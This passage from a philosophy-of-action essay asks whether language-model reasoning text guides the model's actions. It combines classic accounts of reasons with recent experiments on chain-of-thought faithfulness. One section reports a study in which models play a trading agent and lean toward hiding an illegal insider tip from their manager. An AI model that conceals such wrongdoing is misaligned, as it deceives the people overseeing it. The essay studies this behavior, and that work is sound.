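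The climber's case differs from the soprano's. The thought of letting go unnerves him because of its content, and a thought about lunch would not have done so. That content therefore affects what his hand does, but by upsetting him rather than by counting in favor of letting go.

### Taking premises to support a conclusion

The same problem arises for inference, in which a person moves from premises to a conclusion. In "What is Inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian imagines a habitually depressed man. Whenever the man thinks he is having a lot of fun, the thought causes him to think there is a lot of suffering in the world. The content of the first thought plays a part in causing the second, but he does not infer the second from the first, because he does not regard his fun as evidence of suffering.

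Boghossian concludes that a person who infers something must take her premises to support the conclusion, and must draw it because of this. He calls this the taking condition. He finds a similar idea in Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, who described inferring as making a judgment because one is aware that other truths justify it.

The condition threatens to start a regress like the one in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise a short argument about a triangle:

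- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise can always ask for another premise of this kind before he draws the conclusion, however many he has accepted.

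If taking A and B to support Z is a further belief, it looks just like premise C. The thinker now believes A, B and C but still has to get from them to Z. If she does this by inference, the taking condition requires her to take A, B and C to support Z, which is a further belief, D. The same problem then arises with D, and so on, so she could never finish even the simplest inference.

One reply is that the taking is implicit in how the person handles her premises, and is not a further premise. She would give up the conclusion if she lost confidence in a premise, and she would cite the premises if someone challenged her. John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) describes reasoning as following a rule, which involves a disposition to move from premises to conclusion in a way that seems right to the reasoner and remains open to correction. This fits ordinary reasoning, since people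 rarely stop to consider whether their premises support their conclusion.

Dispositions alone may be too weak a requirement, however. The depressed man's gloomy thought might also disappear whenever he stopped believing that he was having fun. But he lacks any sense that the thought is correct given that belief, and any readiness to check it. Broome's account includes both, but critics can ask whether seeming right differs from taking one thought to support another.

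Boghossian explains taking premises to support a conclusion as following a rule of inference, but he then finds rule-following difficult to explain. If following a rule means having it in mind and working out what it requires in a particular case, the working out is another inference. He suggests that we may have to accept rule-following as a notion we can't analyze further.

Others reject the condition. Crispin Wright, in his 2014 comment on Boghossian's paper, proposes that a person infers when she accepts a conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises, without needing any further attitude about whether the premises support it. His proposal allows for young children, who seem to reason before they have any concept of evidence, and it avoids the regress. But it relies on the phrase "for the reason that", which Davidson could not explain in purely causal terms, so Wright would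 need another way to distinguish inference from the depressed man's chain of thought.

The implicit version is the most promising of these replies because it preserves that distinction without adding a premise. It also suggests that the problem with the climber is that he loosened his grip because of a thought that favored letting go, without responding to that thought as a point in favor of letting go.

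### Accounts that do not start from causes

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began from the question "Why?" that we ask people about their actions. Her best-known example is a man moving a pump handle. Asked why he is moving his arm, he may say that he is pumping water. He is pumping to fill the tank of a house, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each aim makes sense of the action before it.

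She distinguishes such answers from reports of what made something happen. Someone who has knocked a cup off a table may explain that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He knows the cause, which is a mental event, but he had no aim in knocking the cup off.

On Anscombe's view, an agent knows without observation what he is doing and why. The man at the pump doesn't watch his arm to find out that he is pumping, or study his behavior for clues about his purpose. If he says he was not aware of pumping, he was not doing so intentionally. Anscombe compares a shopper's list with the record a detective makes while following him. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper may have bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

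The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action raises doubts about the claim that this knowledge involves no observation, since bodily sensations surely help us know how our limbs are moving. Anscombe denied only that we rely on sensations we could describe separately from the movement. But someone who sees a goldfinch doesn't infer its presence from separately describable visual impressions either, yet she knows by observation that it is there. Agents can also act intentionally without the knowledge Anscombe describes. In a well-known counterexample, a man presses hard to write through ten sheets of carbon paper. He may be making ten copies intentionally, although he doubts that the last one will be legible.

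It is also unclear how Anscombe's approach would deal with a person who has two reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and sincerely says that he did it to save Charles pain, although he also wanted Charles out of the way. He may be mistaken about which motive made him do it, so his answer can't settle the matter. A follower of Anscombe could look instead at what he would have done if Charles's pain had stopped. This is a good test, but causal theorists can explain why it works simply by saying that removing the motive that moved him would have removed the cause of his act.

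Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), doubts that reasons could be causes in the way Davidson supposed. If a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, the rain, not her belief about it, counts in favor of taking the umbrella. A person's state of mind is her reason only in unusual cases, as when someone notices that she believes rats live in her shoes and decides to see a doctor. *Reasons for Action* (2011) also criticizes Davidson's answer for making it hard to see how the agent's own reasons help to explain the action.

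If the woman wrongly believes it is raining, her reason for taking the umbrella is still that it is raining, but nonexistent rain can't cause anything. Dancy accepts that something that is not the case can explain an action, and concludes that such explanations are not causal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, causal theorists can agree with Dancy about what reasons are. They can say that the woman's believing it is raining causes her action, while her reason is what she believes. Davidson made a similar point in 1963. Your stepping on my toes doesn't explain why I step on yours unless I believe that you did it, and the belief explains my action whether or not it is true. The causal theorists' reply seems sufficient. Dancy also has to answer Davidson's original challenge. The woman may have believed both that it was raining and that the umbrella matched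 her coat, and we can't tell from these beliefs which consideration she acted on.

### People who misreport what influenced them

Davidson thought that people are only occasionally wrong about their reasons, but psychologists soon presented evidence of widespread error. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment they ran in a store, disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality, and then asked why they had chosen it.

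People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson had not been looking for this effect and were unsure what produced it. They suggest that people may have carried over a shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing.

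They argue that people often explain their choices by consulting general beliefs about what usually causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. In another experiment that supports this, they had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. Because the two groups' answers were so similar, the readers probably didn't get theirs by observing their own thinking.

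Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some people in the store may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The influence under study may also have been less important than the one a participant mentioned.

Their word-association experiment illustrates this last problem. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them, among other things, to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as the reason. But about half of those who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so a student who said she answered "Tide" because her mother used it may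 have been right.

Some psychologists later objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency cites a 1988 review by Peter White as evidence of serious methodological problems in the research. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that discussions of the stockings experiment have confused a process of deciding with its causes. A shopper might know by introspection how she made up her mind without knowing what caused her to decide by that process.

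The stocking experiment is consistent with this. Perhaps looking at a pair last made it seem softer, and the shopper chose it because it seemed softer. Her explanation would then be true but would omit why the pair seemed softer. Alternatively, position may have determined her choice directly, and she may have thought of the softness only when the interviewer asked. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that position influenced the group's choices.

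According to the same entry, Nisbett and Wilson rejected the conclusion that ordinary reason explanations are not causal. They were challenging a view about how people know their reasons, and people who rely on general beliefs about causes will often name the right cause. Their results are also compatible with much of Anscombe's claim. Every shopper presumably knew, without watching herself, that she was pointing to a pair of stockings and that she was doing so to answer the interviewer. She was mistaken about why she had pointed to that pair rather than one of the other three.

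## Which property guiding action requires

A shopper can choose a pair of stockings for a reason even if she is wrong about what drew her to it. Similarly, when the loan agent writes about income and then refuses the loan, we can ask whether the text led it to refuse, and whether the text had to be causally relevant, complete or explanatorily faithful to do so.

Here, reasoning text guides an action if its content affects the action through what it supports. For example, content that favors refusal makes refusal more likely. Influence alone is not enough, because a thought can cause a movement in the wrong way, as Davidson's climber shows. A text that changes a decision only by confusing the model therefore does not guide that decision.

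This is a weaker requirement than Boghossian's taking condition. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that on accounts this demanding, models can't reason if they have no beliefs. They add that many philosophers reject these accounts because they also rule out unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. They describe two conditions that an internal state must meet to represent something. It must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system must use that information.

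Both conditions also make sense for a sentence. "The repayments are too high" carries information about repayments if the agent tends to write it only when they are high. The agent uses the sentence if changing it changes the decision as its meaning would lead us to expect. A sentence can guide an action only if the agent uses it, but it does not have to be correct.

### Influence through content

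A text must have some causal relevance to guide an action through its content. Some other content would have led the model to act differently, either on this input or on one where the stated reason would matter. Otherwise the engineer could replace the argument with a recipe and the model would behave the same in every situation.

Causal relevance is not enough, however. The model that copies the last option letter depends entirely on its text but ignores the argument.

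The same problem can arise with actions. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave agents six possible actions and tested whether they responded to the information that should decide between them. The score is

B = share of correct actions when the decisive information changes − share of needless changes when only irrelevant details change.

An agent that gets 90% of the cases requiring a change of action right and makes needless changes in 5% of the others scores 0.85. The subtraction penalizes an agent that reacts to everything. In a related experiment, two models chose correctly every time when they received only the decisive information. But this information contained a code for the required action, so the models could have succeeded by copying it. When the information came from a different case, one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, still followed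 it 95.8% of the time. Jia makes no claim about whether a model's reasoning causes its actions.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested an agent with and without reasoning. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Between its commands, a background job sometimes switched a file's lock and reported which file it had switched, but not whether that file was now locked. The agent could work this out from the history in its prompt. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command.

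On a set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning lowered this rate from 49% to 6%. An equally long string of dots made little difference, and an accurate table of the locks lowered the rate only to 32%. The model therefore benefited from the content of its reasoning, including content beyond the facts about the locks.

The researchers then wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. When the locked history kept its own reasoning, neither of the two models tested ever moved the file. When it was given the reasoning written for the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the file really was unlocked, the models moved it in 45 and 41 pairs respectively, so they acted on the reasoning almost regardless of the history.

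However, editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The rest of the text still contained the model's plan, and Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that the action seems to follow the plan. The model could again be copying a verdict. The lock probably mattered while the model was writing, since it wrote different plans for locked and unlocked files. A better test would change the statement partway through the text and let the model write its own plan from there.

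In a harder version, where the lock switched once before the decision, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file, whether it was locked or unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 7 of 303 pairs and the unlocked file in 12. Swapping the reasoning raised its moves of locked files only to 12, but this small increase doesn't show that the model is an exception, because its reasoning rarely led to a move even when the file was unlocked.

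### Text as a standing check

Frankfurt's driver guides his coasting car without touching the controls, and reasoning text might guide in a similar way. Suppose the loan agent writes "refuse if the repayments exceed a third of income" and then approves an application whose repayments are a tenth of income. Deleting the sentence would not change this decision, but the sentence might still have made the agent refuse if the repayments had exceeded a third of income.

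This is a good objection to testing causal relevance on a single input. But the driver counts as guiding the car because he would brake if a child ran into the road. The engineer can test the sentence in the same way, by raising the loan until the repayments take half the income. If the agent refuses with the sentence and approves without it, the sentence works as a check. If it refuses either way because the bank's instructions contain the same limit, the sentence is at most a backup, and she would have to remove the limit from the instructions to find out whether it is one. If the sentence makes no difference in any such situation, it is not guiding the agent.

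The comparison with the driver is also imperfect because he watches the road, whereas a sentence works as a check only if the model rereads it in light of new information. Mouseli and Moayedi examined 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an event locked it. When the model acted without reasoning again, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its earlier notes in view and in 10 without them. Reasoning again made it more responsive to such changes, but it still moved the file in 21 cases with the notes in view.

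### Naming the reason

Guiding action doesn't require completeness. If softness led the shopper to her stockings, it guided her choice even though she couldn't have named their position as an influence. If acting for a reason required naming every influence, people would hardly ever act for reasons.

The postcode agent, whose text about income secretly depends on the applicant's area, is similar. It resembles a prejudiced loan officer who sees a postcode in a poor area, comes to believe that the applicant's income is too low, and refuses the loan because of that belief. The agent's text guides the refusal, but the postcode determines its content. In Millière and Buckner's terms, the agent uses a sentence about income that carries no information about income.

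Completeness is not sufficient either. The rule agent correctly names both influences on its decisions, but its text has no effect on them.

A follower of Anscombe could reply that a person who acts for a reason must at least be able to state it. This requirement is much weaker, and for reasoning text it follows from the definition of guidance, since a text can guide only through content it has. The text must therefore state or clearly imply the consideration on which the model acts, but it can leave out what led the model to that consideration.

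The model must also have written it before acting. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why a later statement is not enough. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were told to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt had assigned a secret choice, they named it correctly in all 160 cases.

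Their explanations also followed whichever option random sampling had selected, so they can't show that the reason was present before the choice. Reasoning written before an action could serve as the shopper's list in Anscombe's comparison, while a later explanation is more like the detective's record.

### Prediction and the reason at work

Explanatory faithfulness is neither sufficient nor necessary for guiding action. A clerk's accurate notes of a judge's reasons can help a lawyer predict the judge's next ruling, but they don't guide that ruling. The postcode agent's text does guide its refusals, even though it misleads an officer who tries to predict them.

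Prediction across altered inputs can still help identify the reason behind an action. To find out whether a man exercises to lose weight or to see his friend, we could check whether he still goes to the gym when the friend is away. For the loan agent, the useful forms are those on which income and postcode favor different decisions, because a form on which both favor refusal gives no evidence about which is the agent's reason. Suppose these are the only two candidates, and the agent's decisions fit its actual reason on 90% of the useful forms. Each independent decision that fits income then multiplies the odds in favor of income by 0.9/0.1, or nine, so three such decisions multiply them by 729.

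*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) uses a weaker standard from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. One such situation may show that a system can respond to reasons, but identifying the reason behind a particular refusal takes more than one. Even a long series of correct predictions would not show whether the reason affected the refusal through the text.

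### Deliberation in hidden computation

On a rival view, the model deliberates in its hidden computation and the text only reports the result. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses:

- Reasoning happens mainly in a sequence of hidden states, with the text as a "partial interface".
- Reasoning happens mainly in the written text.
- Most of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

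If the hidden states matter most, changing them should alter the reasoning even when the text is incomplete or misleading. If the text matters most, changing its meaning should have the strongest effect. If extra computation matters most, using it in other ways should work about as well.

Wang prefers the first hypothesis as a default. The evidence includes experiments in which researchers could predict from hidden states whether an answer would be correct before the text reached it. In other experiments, altering a few internal features improved accuracy without written reasoning. Wang accepts that many of these experiments did not hold the amount of computation constant, and that the text may matter more in tasks that require explicit intermediate steps.

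If this view is right, hidden states guide both the action and the writing. "The agent refused because the repayments were too high" could still be true, since a hidden state representing the repayments could have led to the refusal. But the written sentence would not have contributed to the refusal, and an engineer who wanted to change the decision would have to change the hidden state. The text would be evidence about the agent's reason, and its value as evidence would depend on how accurately the model reports.

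Sekatskaya takes a strong form of this view. Citing research on an internal workspace in advanced models, she describes deliberation that occurs "entirely prior to token generation". This could mean before each token or before the first one. Some hidden computation precedes every token, but the computation before the thousandth token can use the 999 earlier ones. To show that the text only reports a decision, one would have to show that the deliberation ended before the first token, or at least that the earlier tokens did not affect it.

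The tool-call experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues is closer to what this requires, since probes could predict the model's decision before it wrote any reasoning. But a hidden decision doesn't show that there was hidden deliberation. Their steering pattern was the average difference between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it did not. Adding this pattern pushed the model toward a tool call whether or not the tool was useful. In one example, the model responded to a request for a song by setting the volume to 100. This effect is more like the climber's nervousness than like weighing a reason.

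Their probes also became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, so the drop can't be explained by using a probe at the wrong position. Starting to write may have made the decision less settled, or the information may have changed into a form that a simple probe can't detect.

A model might instead deliberate using both hidden computation and text, as an accountant does a long sum partly in her head and partly on paper. It would write a step, read it back and use it to compute the next. Millière and Buckner warn against assuming this, citing evidence that the validity of a reasoning text can have little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models can perform better after training on nonsensical reasoning. Researchers therefore have to show in each case that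 the model uses the written step.

### Moving through a grid world

According to Wang, the case for hidden reasoning would weaken if changes to the text repeatedly had more effect than comparable changes to hidden states. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how both kinds of change affected an agent's actions. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. At each step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

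The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through, so the model does not seem to have decided before the text began. But in 753 decisions where the text explicitly announced a move, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens, so an observer who waited for the announcement would have learned of the decision late.

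To test whether the text influenced the move, they combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. In 396 such pairs, the move that matched the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt. This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. That is surprising, because the move was normally still quite uncertain at that stage, and it may be partly due to which decisions they selected.

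Another test added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice in every case where the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. But the added sentence named a move and gave the model no chance to reason further, so the test is close to the copying case. The transplanted reasoning is better evidence of guidance, although some of it may also have named a move.

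Changes to the hidden states had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens, where they could tell fairly well how settled the model's decision was. Steering toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change of equal size. Replacing the whole internal state at these tokens with one from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of pairs.

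This counts somewhat against the hidden-deliberation view, but the comparison is uneven. The added sentence was an instruction to the model, whereas the edits affected only a few tokens and left the rest of the text available to it. Activations that reveal how decided a model is may also be a poor place to control which move it favors, since these are different properties.

The "belief-action gap" in the title is the value lost by not choosing the best move, given the agent's estimated beliefs:

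R = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move.

If the best move is worth 0.8 under those beliefs and the agent chooses one worth 0.5, the gap is 0.3. The researchers estimated beliefs from activations and inferred values from the agent's choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, even though the agent's position had become harder to read from its activations. Reasoning may therefore improve how a model uses information without making the information more precise. But the evidence is weak because the researchers fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, and these predicted new moves correctly only 29.2% and 45.2% of the time, respectively, when guessing would give 25%.

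In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. But that answer was not part of its reasoning text, so these cases don't show that the model ignored what it had written.

### Stated values and advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models state with the advice they give. They wrote 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, a model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In separate runs, it gave advice either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model then judged which values the advice supported.

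They measured the match with a macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to the three possible stances and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On 500 scenarios, the results were:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

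Reasoning made three models' advice less consistent with the values they stated in a separate query, and one model's more consistent. The score doesn't compare the advice with the reasoning that preceded it, so the results don't establish what Rakshit and colleagues call "pseudo-deliberation", in which the reasoning looks principled but the behavior doesn't match it. Someone who says that achievement matters may think about a friend's exhaustion and advise the friend to leave a demanding job. Deliberation has then changed the advice, making it less consistent with the earlier statement.

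In the same study, GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but took no stance on them in its advice. The reasoning may have had no effect on the advice, or it may have led the model to treat these values as unimportant.

The researchers then tried correcting the advice to fit a target set of values. Rewriting the finished advice worked better than repairing the reasoning and generating new advice from it. This is some evidence that changes to the reasoning carry over only partly to the advice, but rewriting also had an advantage because it directly changed the text that the researchers scored.

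### Deception and the source of an objective

Shkolnikov applies Davidson's distinction to deception. A model may make a false statement that would serve some objective, but this doesn't show that it made the statement because of the objective. In one experiment, a fictional trading agent buys shares after an illegal tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the two models preferred to answer falsely.

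Both models leaned further toward concealment when Amy was unaware of the tip, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. The models were therefore sensitive to whether the answer could mislead her, which is evidence about the reason for the answer. However, the effect was much larger with positively worded questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively worded ones (8 points and 1 point).

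In another experiment, Alpha was told to maximize its returns. If this objective had guided the answer, concealment should have risen when hiding the tip preserved the profits and fallen when hiding it lost them. Concealment rose in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. The smaller increases when hiding the tip lost the profits are consistent with some sensitivity to profit, but checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the payoffs.

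Giving the models an objective also had less effect than giving them a method. Explicitly telling them not to mention the source of the information raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only the objective and a motive to conceal. When the models reasoned first, about 87% of their texts stated the answer before Shkolnikov measured the preference, so the measurement partly tested whether the models would repeat that answer. Gaps of 36 and 29 points remained after cutting off the texts just before they stated the answer. This comparison varied the prompts, so it doesn't show what the reasoning text contributed.

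Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments identifies an objective belonging to the model itself, since the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software could have supplied it. That is reasonable as a conclusion about the objective's origin, but Davidson's distinction doesn't require a reason to originate with the person who acts on it. A man who wants to lose weight because his doctor told him to can still exercise for that reason. Likewise, the loan agent's reasoning could guide its refusals even though the bank supplied its objective. The origin of an objective matters more to questions of agency and responsibility.

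### Evidence that a text guided an action

To support the claim "this text guided this action", a study would have to show the following:

1. **The model wrote the text before it acted.** Researchers need the raw text, because a summary or later explanation can't have led to the action.

2. **Changing the content changes the action in the direction that the new content supports.** A paraphrase should leave the action the same, and filler of equal length should not have the same effect as the original. Mouseli and Moayedi come closest to this with their swapped reasoning and rows of dots.

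3. **The reasons matter as well as the verdict.** Researchers could change a reason partway through, remove any stated plan, and let the model write the rest. If the new reason leads to a new plan and a new action, the model is not merely copying a conclusion.

4. **A text that seems to have no effect makes a difference where its reason would matter.** For a standing check, this means creating a situation that calls for intervention and removing any backup in the prompt.

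5. **The action follows the stated reason when rival reasons would lead elsewhere.** It should also stay the same when only irrelevant details change, as Jia's score requires.

6. **The original text made a difference.** A model may follow an edited text even though it didn't need the original. Researchers could compare the original with other texts that the same model wrote for the same prompt.

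7. **The effect is large enough to support a claim about one action.** If the loan agent refuses an application 95% of the time with its original text and 90% of the time with alternatives, most of its refusals would probably have happened anyway. If the figures are 95% and 5%, the engineer has good grounds for saying that the text led to this refusal.
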